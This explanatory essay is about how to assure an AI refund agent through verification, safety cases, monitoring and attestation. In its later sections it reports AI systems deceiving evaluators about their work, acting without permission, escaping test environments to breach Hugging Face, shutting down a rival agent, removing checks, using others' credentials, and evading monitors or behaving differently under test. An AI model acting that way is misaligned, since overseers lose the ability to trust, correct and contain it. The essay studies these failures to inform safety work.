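| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Reworded sentences get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Instructions fit the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
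| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives tiny changes to every pixel | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. The tool proved every property of VGG16, the largest network, but could not settle more than a third of the properties of vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 properties allow a change to only a single pixel, which probably leaves most neurons fixed as on or off. The organisers of the transformer set also deliberately made it harder by removing properties that a simple method could prove and those with easily found counterexamples.

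Even so, these transformers have only two or three layers and label only about 60% of test pictures correctly. Commercial language models use the same basic design but have billions of parameters.

The properties are also narrow. Most of the image questions are about whether the label of one photograph stays the same if each pixel changes by up to, say, 1/255 of its range. Each photograph needs its own proof, and a proof that the label stays the same doesn't show that the label is correct.

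Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it becomes less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to resist changes of 2/255, correctly labels 83.5% of pictures in a standard test set, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66.0% keep their correct label under any such change. A network of the same design trained to resist changes of 8/255 correctly labels 57.2%, and 35.5% provably keep their correct label under changes of that size. Across six networks trained this way, about 5% of the questions were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

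### Can the provers be trusted?

Verification tools are programs and have bugs. In the main part of the competition, 8 of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, incurred at least one penalty. Not all the penalties were for false proofs. One tool received 955, partly because a late bug garbled the counterexamples it had found.

Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false proof may look exactly like a correct one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. That result may be correct, but it deserves some suspicion because the set contains hardly any false properties that could expose a faulty tool. ACT also proved far fewer properties than the winner on the CIFAR-100 networks (35 compared with 127).

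Vibecheck, the second-place tool, which its developers had an AI coding assistant write over two months, had no penalties. That is a good record, but it has the same limits as any test record. It would be sounder for each tool to write out its full proof so that a small, separate program could check every step. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Rounding also casts doubt on proofs. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every operation, and two computers may round differently. Although the example network never exceeds 0.5 in exact arithmetic, a running copy might return 0.50000001. That output would break a proved bound of y ≤ 0.5, though not one of y ≤ 0.6. The organisers specified the software used to check counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues concede that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every machine.

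### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing only needs to run a network many times, so it also works for networks that are too large for a solver, which has to examine the network's inner workings. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the main result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To label a picture, a smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all the copies and returns the most common label.

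Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy this most common label, and suppose p is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every picture within a distance R of the original:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and R ≈ 1.16.

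In the proof, the worst case is a network with the same p whose label changes at a flat boundary exactly R away from the picture. An attacker who moves the picture a distance r straight towards this boundary lowers the probability of the original label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half while r is less than R. In the example, a change of size 1 lowers it from 99% to about 63%, so the original label still wins the vote. Under the same change, every other network with the same p gives the original label at least as high a probability.

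This guarantee holds only with high probability, because the classifier has to estimate p from a sample. The 3/n rule from statistical testing applies again. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, we can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99 and that the radius of 1.16 holds. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take about 1.8 million copies, all with the same label. More noise would also widen the radius, but it obscures the picture and makes the network less accurate.

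The guarantee also covers only small changes of one defined kind. Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that was correct and certified within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of pictures. A typical ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1. Within that distance, an attacker could change one value by half its range, or all of them by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. A sticker on a road sign would usually exceed this limit. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of the method that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, as well as a series of negative results about the method.

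None of this transfers easily to a refund agent, because there is no obvious way to add Gaussian noise to a word, and a forged doctor's letter isn't a slightly altered copy of a genuine one.

### Language models

The competition's sentence classifiers come closest to the refund agent's work. They sort messages into two classes, for example by whether the sender is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. To write the specification, the researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, with typos, changed words and full paraphrases. They drew the smallest box around all the resulting points, and the tools then had to prove that every point in the box gets the right label.

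The tools settled all 1,080 of these questions within 20 seconds each and found counterexamples for 61% of them. Some of these failures may never occur in use, because each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers and there may be no sentence that produces it. The proofs are also limited, because a passenger may use a wording whose numbers fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Each proof covers only the small network of 4,000 parameters, not the language model that supplies its numbers.

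Some researchers are trying to verify language models themselves. ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper cited by Ladner and colleagues, works towards bounds for large GPT models. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, in which a program explores the paths a system could follow and calculates how likely they are to satisfy a stated property. Any such search has to be limited, because a model that chooses each piece of text from 50,000 options has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs that are just ten pieces long.

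The main difficulty is writing the specification, and faster solvers would not remove it. A solver needs a formula that separates correct readings of a passenger's message from incorrect ones. Anyone who could write that formula could use it to process refunds and would have little need for the language model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof from single networks to the effects that AI systems have on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) they define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

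- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions could affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces the evidence that the system satisfies the specification, given the world model. This can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For the refund agent, the world model would describe the booking system, the bank and the messages passengers might send. The specification would forbid unauthorised payments, and the verifier would have to show that none could occur, or that they would occur below a stated rate.

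The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful systems should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks their actions. In May 2026 its director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents write software and prove it correct. The programme will focus first on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027.

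Software is a promising place to start because there are precedents. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified components, among them an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But writing the proofs was laborious, and the effort has historically grown steeply with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

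### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs work on fully specified systems of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, Dickson adds, proving something about the physical world would require far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone is likely to have.

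Harm is also hard to specify. Scientists do not know what much of human RNA does, and in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving something biologically harmless would in effect require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours using AI to write verified software, but he does not think it can replace other AI safety work. One of his reasons is that developers who restricted themselves to such tools could not compete with those who built generally capable AI.

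*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this. A world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where the facts are uncertain, it can cautiously allow for more outcomes than could really happen. Ammann's plan adds monitoring during use, to detect when events no longer fit the model. It also answers the complaint about the effort of finding proofs. An AI system can find them, and nobody has to trust that system, because a small, well-understood program can check the result.

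The reply about cost is persuasive, but the one about caution is only partly so. An overly cautious world model can prevent the verifier from proving something true, just as loose intervals did for the small network by allowing y to reach 1. If the airline's world model allows for any letter to be a forgery, the verifier can approve only an agent that never pays based on a letter. A less cautious model would need an estimate of how often people forge letters, and the guarantee would be no more reliable than that estimate.

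Hatfield-Dodds's point about specification seems the strongest, and easier proofs make it more pressing. Ammann writes that as proof search improves, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read and judge. Her programme's shift to cybersecurity also fits Dickson's argument rather well, although she gives other reasons for it. Software is a system of explicit rules, and "this program never writes outside its own memory" is much easier to formalise than "this molecule is harmless".

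Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, under very strict definitions of those terms. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human capability. The result doesn't rule out proving a narrower claim, such as a limit on what a refund agent can spend.

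### What the airline could prove

The airline can get a useful proof if the agent does not send money itself. Suppose it only proposes payments to a short program written in ordinary code, and only that program can instruct the bank. Let C be the most that the airline is willing to pay out in a day, and T the total paid so far. When the agent proposes to pay an amount a, the program takes these steps:

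1. It checks that a is positive and that the card is the one on the booking.
2. It checks that T + a ≤ C.
3. If both checks succeed, it adds a to T and sends the payment. Otherwise it refuses.

The proof that T never exceeds C is short. At the start of the day T is 0, which is within the limit. If T is within the limit before a proposal, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the program either refuses and leaves T unchanged or pays an amount that it has just checked will keep T within the limit. By induction, T stays within the limit after any number of proposals, whatever the agent asks for and even if someone has tricked it into asking.

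This proof does not depend on any property of the language model, so it would still hold if the operator replaced the model, whereas a record of successful tests would not.

The proof depends on assumptions about everything around the program. It assumes that proposals arrive one at a time. Suppose C is €500, T is €460, and two proposals for €40 arrive together. If the program checks both before it updates T, each appears to bring the total to exactly €500, and the airline pays out €540. The proof also assumes that the booking record is correct. If the agent can edit bookings, it can put a new card on one and then send the refund to that card. An auditor should spend more time on these assumptions than on the induction.

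The operator's claim is about unauthorised refunds, and a spending limit only caps their cost. Code can also enforce much of the refund policy, including rules about fare type, departure time and earlier refunds on the same booking. It cannot establish whether a doctor's letter is genuine or whether the illness it describes qualifies for an exemption. For those requests the airline depends on the model's judgement, and no current method can prove that the model interprets each one correctly.

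Proof can still reduce the time spent on testing. Suppose verified code decides every request except those for medical exemptions, which make up 2% of the total. The agent then meets the overall limit of 1 unauthorised refund in 10,000 requests as long as it wrongly pays fewer than 1 in 200 of the medical ones. By the 3/n rule, 600 medical requests without a wrong payment would show this with 95% confidence, whereas testing without the proof would take 30,000 requests of all kinds. At 2,000 requests a day, 40 of them medical, the airline would still need 15 days to collect the cases, but at five minutes a case its staff would spend 50 hours checking them instead of 2,500. The calculation fails if medical requests become more common, which might happen because dishonest passengers who can't get a refund any other way could claim to be ill.

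## How can test results support a claim about behaviour in use?

The operator of the airline's refund agent may have 30,000 clean test results and a proof that daily refunds stay under a limit, but its claim is about requests that passengers have not sent yet. A safety case sets out the argument needed to connect this evidence to the live service. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries were using safety cases before people debated their use for the most advanced AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies building the most capable AI systems should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

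### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety cases for autonomous vehicles and similar machines. Each case consists of claims about the system, evidence that bears on those claims, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports them. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to check, so the writer makes it more precise and splits it into sub-claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one.

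The writer also lists defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail. Some suggest that a claim is false, as when a clerk finds a wrong refund in the test log. Others only weaken the support for a claim. If the program that marks the tests can't recognise a forged doctor's letter, a log with no errors is weaker evidence, though the agent may still have made no mistakes.

For the refund agent, the top claim might be that over the next three months it will make an unauthorised refund on fewer than 1 in 10,000 live requests. The operator argues that the agent made none in 30,000 test requests, and that the live service will be like the test. This argument depends on at least ten claims being true.

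| | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The definition of "unauthorised" covers every payment the airline wants to prevent | Review by the airline's finance staff | It leaves out travel vouchers |
| 2 | The test requests are a fair sample of last year's | Sampling records | The archive omits conversations that passengers abandoned |
| 3 | The marking program detects unauthorised refunds | Planted cases | It accepts forged letters |
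| 4 | The agent made no unauthorised refund in the test | Log of 30,000 requests | Staff deleted some failures as "technical errors" |
| 5 | The results are independent enough for the 3/n formula | Search for near-duplicates | Most requests are variations on a few |
| 6 | Simulated passengers behave like real ones | Comparison with real conversations | They never lie or lose their temper |
| 7 | The agent treats test requests like real ones | Comparison with a limited live trial | It recognises the simulation |
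| 8 | The next three months' requests will resemble last year's | Booking forecasts | A strike, or a new kind of fraud |
| 9 | The airline runs the version that the operator tested | Deployment records | Someone has reworded the agent's instructions |
| 10 | The live databases and payment system work as they did in the test | Trial payments | Live bookings update late |

The operator answers a defeater with more evidence or a further claim, so the case grows as people criticise it. For example, if planted cases show that the marking program misses forged letters, the operator has to repair the program and mark the tests again, or narrow the top claim to requests without letters.

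### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the airline is 95% confident in each of the ten claims. If the doubts are independent, its confidence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Even if the doubts about the ten claims are not independent, the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 10 × 5% = 50%. The argument therefore supports its conclusion with at least 50% confidence. Confidence falls to 50% if no two claims can be false together, and stays at 95% if all ten doubts have a single cause, so that the claims are either all true or all false.

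To be 95% confident in the whole argument without assuming anything about how the claims depend on each other, the airline would need about 99.5% confidence in each claim. It might reach that level for the arithmetic or the deployment records, but hardly anyone could justify it for the claim that simulated passengers behave like real ones.

The result is a lower limit on confidence in the agent, because an agent can meet its target even when one step in the argument for it is wrong. The individual figures are also judgements. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the calculation of overall confidence as "very much a research topic" and say that assessors often just judge whether any defeater still matters. The calculation is still a useful warning that someone who feels fairly sure of every step may be justified in having little more than 50% confidence in the conclusion.

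It also shows where to spend effort. If the airline is 99% confident in nine independent claims and 70% confident in the tenth, its overall confidence is about 64%. Raising the tenth to 90% would increase the total to 82%, while making the other nine certain would increase it only to 70%. For AI systems, the weakest claim is usually in the last five rows of the table, which connect the test to the live service.

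Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of step substitution, because it replaces a claim about one object (here, the live agent) with a claim about an equivalent object (the tested agent). Another 30,000 clean results would provide more evidence about the tested agent, but its equivalence to the live one would remain just as doubtful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings.

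### Changed conditions

In an older medical case, a model performed much worse in use than its developer had reported. Epic, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, supplied a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on how well it rated patients with sepsis as higher risk than patients without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, measured a score of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of those patients had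 sepsis.

Conditions had also changed within the same hospital. Michigan had switched the alerts off in April 2020, after Covid patients began setting off false ones. In 2022 Epic changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on those orders can score well on old records and still give little early warning.

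Test results for an AI agent may not hold when its tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described the limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and the company paused access. The model's persistence had given it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. Similarly, an airline that tests its refund agent on five-message conversations would know little about how the agent treats a passenger who argues for two hours.

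### Models that recognise tests

Unlike the sepsis model, a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, and may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. Developers call this evaluation awareness, and it appears to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model), where OpenAI stated that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

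In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use, contrary to the natural worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared six models' results on a test of whether agents respect warnings with the models' behaviour in similar real cases from the anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

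The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as a trick. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases to real ones and that six models are a small sample.

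If the error depends on the purpose a model infers for a test, the next test could err in either direction, so we can't assume that tests err on the safe side. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help rank models even though it gave the wrong rate for each. An airline could use such a test to choose between two refund agents, but not to show that either errs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests.

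One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which researchers take recent conversations, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each one and have a new model continue it. For an agent that uses tools, a second language model simulates the tools' replies. OpenAI has used the method to find blind spots in its older tests. But it acknowledges that an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can reveal that the agent is being tested, and that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be for the next. The claim that test and use are equivalent therefore needs new evidence for each new model.

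### New versions

A newer version of a model may be better on average but worse at the task that matters. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) also declined, and OpenAI then had to adjust which requests they refuse. Someone who relied on GPT-6 Astra's results to judge either reporting or jailbreak resistance would have been wrong about GPT-6.2 Astra.

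Tests can miss a problem that appears in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the results of its usual tests had looked good, but none of those tests specifically measured sycophancy.

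A safety case can reduce the work of retesting because it shows which claims a change affects. If the refund operator rewords the agent's instructions, it has to repeat the test but can keep the definition of an unauthorised refund and the sampling of last year's requests. Bloomfield and colleagues cover updates in a separate part of the case, where the writer has to show that each agreed change is adequate, that staff make and deploy it correctly, and that the organisation has the means to do both.

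### How developers argue for safety in 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which its agents had broken out of their test environments, OpenAI published initial guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and as admitting that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and not the later use of the model inside or outside the company. They ask developers to:

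- check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and track how often models recognise tests
- contain models in isolated environments, and attack those environments to find gaps
- monitor agents during training, and keep records of their actions that nobody can alter

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, each with veto power, should review the case before a training run starts. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

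These precautions are sensible, but a safety case also has to argue that they are sufficient. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls this list of precautions a good one but doubts that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The day before it published the guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*) that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. In internal tests, it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about its own actions, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also less likely than earlier models to give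 up when a task got difficult, which Jain called laziness. She described a trade-off between reducing laziness and avoiding the other problems. A refund agent has a similar trade-off, since one that tries harder to help passengers may also pay more of them money they are not owed.

The decision shows that a test result can stop a release, which takes less evidence than showing that a release is safe. Hsu and Arnesen's study suggests that the tests may have overstated how often GPT-6.1 Astra would misbehave in real use. The comparison with its predecessor is more reliable because both models' scores may be wrong in the same direction. This assumes that the two models recognise tests about equally often and guess the tests' purpose in similar ways.

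Anthropic's published reports look more like traditional safety cases. Anthropic issued the first under its current safety policy in February 2026 and another in August. The section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings has eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in its general behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how the company trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour.

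Each of these sub-claims is weaker than the claim they support, because Anthropic rates such misalignment in them as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They can still support the stronger claim, because they are separate lines of evidence for it rather than a chain of steps that must all hold. If four independent lines would each miss a real problem 20% of the time, all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). But a shared flaw could make them fail together, as with a second model that checks the refund agent's payments. One such flaw might be that models recognise when they are being tested, since more than one of Anthropic's lines of evidence probably depends on how models behaved in tests. Anthropic lists as one of the section's limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

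ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic's August report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Part of the reason was that its model Mythos 5 had misled evaluators about the quality of its work and had shut down a rival in an experiment with competing agents. The report appeared on 14 August but covered events only up to 15 July, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In October, METR completed an outside review based solely on the report. It agreed that the risk was low but questioned the method.

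OpenAI has continued to develop its approach. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, it said that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. It also engaged four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developers' intentions. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists them:

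- Training did not incentivise subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The middle two claims depend on the last, because finding no subversion is weak evidence if nobody could have detected it. The last claim may also be the hardest to maintain. OpenAI's system card reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

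Safety cases may eventually become a condition for building stronger models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. For the first level, they suggest criteria that focus on whether people can still monitor the models, but they leave open who would enforce the scheme.

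### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, drawn up over the previous few years, but Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that it had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. They left about 40% of the hazards they identified marked "open" and another 30% unclassified.

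Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. AI developers have plenty of reason for the same bias, since they write safety cases for models they have spent heavily on and want to sell.

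Supporters of safety cases reply that the writer can include opposing arguments in the case. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias among the doubts a case should address, and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. But a list of defeaters contains only the failures that someone has thought of. OpenAI is trying to find others with auditor agents. These AI systems use a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour, and change the tasks as they go. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user.

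The Nimrod case suggests that writing doubts down is not enough. The safety case listed the open hazards, and an independent adviser had taken part, but nobody insisted on answers before the aircraft flew. Explicit defeaters help only when an unanswered one can stop a release and someone who doesn't profit from the release can insist that it be stopped. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety. That seems better than having no written argument, because a critic can find the weak step in a written case much more easily than in a company's unexplained assurance.

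### What monitoring adds

Monitoring after release can check whether the live service is like the test, which pre-release tests do not check. Some monitoring can detect problems before they cause harm. If medical exemptions rise from 2% to 5% of the refund agent's requests, or the agent's instructions no longer match the tested version, part of the safety case has failed, even though the agent may not yet have made a wrong payment. The airline can then send the affected requests to a clerk while the operator runs new tests.

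Other failures appear only in their results. Suppose an update raises the agent's error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or two unauthorised refunds a day. A clerk who spends five minutes on each request can check about 100 random requests in an eight-hour day. She would need ten days on average to find the first error, and by then the airline would have paid about 20 unauthorised refunds. One error wouldn't prove that the rate had risen, because she would have nearly a 10% chance of finding one in ten days even if the rate were still 1 in 10,000. Finding a second would take another ten days on average, and the airline would have paid about 40 by then.

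Automatic monitors can be much faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. In September, when another model reached the live internet during training because of a network misconfiguration, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

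The September result is stronger evidence than the replay, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in July when it ran the replay. But in September, as in July, the model had reached the internet before anyone knew. A monitor prevents harm only if somebody acts between the first detectable sign and the damage. In the Hugging Face attack that gap was more than a day, whereas a refund may leave the airline's account in seconds. The airline could create a delay by holding each refund for 24 hours, but honest passengers would also have to wait.

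Monitors can also miss misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges this about its own, and adds that rare failures can take a long time to appear and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Passengers' complaints won't reliably reveal the errors that monitors miss in the refund agent, because people complain when an airline wrongly refuses them money but seldom when it pays them too much.

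## What can secure hardware and cryptography attest about an AI system?

Tests, proofs and safety cases apply to one particular version of the refund agent. The airline uses the agent over the internet and sees only its replies and payments, so it cannot tell whether the operator still runs the version that passed the tests or has switched to a cheaper model. Anyone who uses an AI model through an API (an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's) has the same problem. Secure hardware and cryptography can show which version is running and what it scored on a test, but not whether the test was good.

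### Can users tell which model is answering?

Large models are expensive to run, so a provider could save money by secretly using a smaller model, or a quantised copy of the right one, which stores its numbers less precisely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, made such substitutions and tried to detect them from outside.

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Ask the model who made it | Models named their family and developer at most, and a provider's hidden instructions could make them claim another identity |
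| Train a classifier to recognise each model's style | About 98% accurate between different models in earlier work, but about 50%, no better than chance, between a model and its quantised copy |
| Compare many answers statistically with those of a genuine copy | No better than chance once the provider used the quantised copy for only a fifth of the answers |
| Run a benchmark | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantised copy 77.8% |
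| Turn off randomness and compare answers word for word | Commercial services never exactly matched a local copy over 100 prompts |

A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues got a clearer signal from log probabilities, which some APIs return and which show the probability the model assigned to each piece of text. But an auditor needs a copy of the genuine model to produce log probabilities for comparison, and a provider can stop returning its own.

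These experiments show that substitution is hard to detect, but they don't show that providers do it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models cheaply or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Of the 24 model endpoints they tested at three of these services, 11 failed a check of the model's fingerprint, the characteristic pattern of its answers. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that fingerprinting supports a finding of substitution but does not prove it. Most of the 17 services are run by anonymous individuals with little reputation to lose, so the failure rate is weak evidence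 about established providers.

Newer tests work better when the difference is large. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged 78% of cases in which a different base model was answering, but only 8% of cases in which the provider had slightly changed the right model's randomness setting. It also flagged 61% of cases in which the provider had changed only how much reasoning the right model did, so a dishonest operator could blame a failed test on such a change.

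Such tests need a reference for comparison. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), for example, first builds a fingerprint of each claimed model. The airline could record a fingerprint of its refund agent during the audit. Checking against it later might reveal that the model had been replaced, but could easily miss a one-sentence change to the agent's instructions, which might matter just as much.

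### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation identifies the software without inferring it from the answers. It relies on hashes, which are short numbers computed from files. Changing a single character of a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the basic procedure. With a random number added to guard against reuse, it would work like this for the refund agent:

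1. The operator loads a program, f, into a trusted execution environment (TEE). The secure hardware hashes f and records the result, m.
2. The airline sends a request, x, which includes a random number that it has never used before. The program processes x, perhaps together with some secret data, s, and produces a reply, r = f(x, s).
3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r) and passes it to the secure hardware.
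4. The hardware signs m and d together, using a private key that the operator's software cannot read.
5. The airline checks the signature against a public key from the manufacturer or cloud company that runs the secure platform.
6. It compares m with the hash it expected, and recomputes d from the request it sent and the reply it received.

If the operator had changed the program, m would be different. If someone had altered the reply on its way to the airline, d would not match. An old document would contain the wrong random number.

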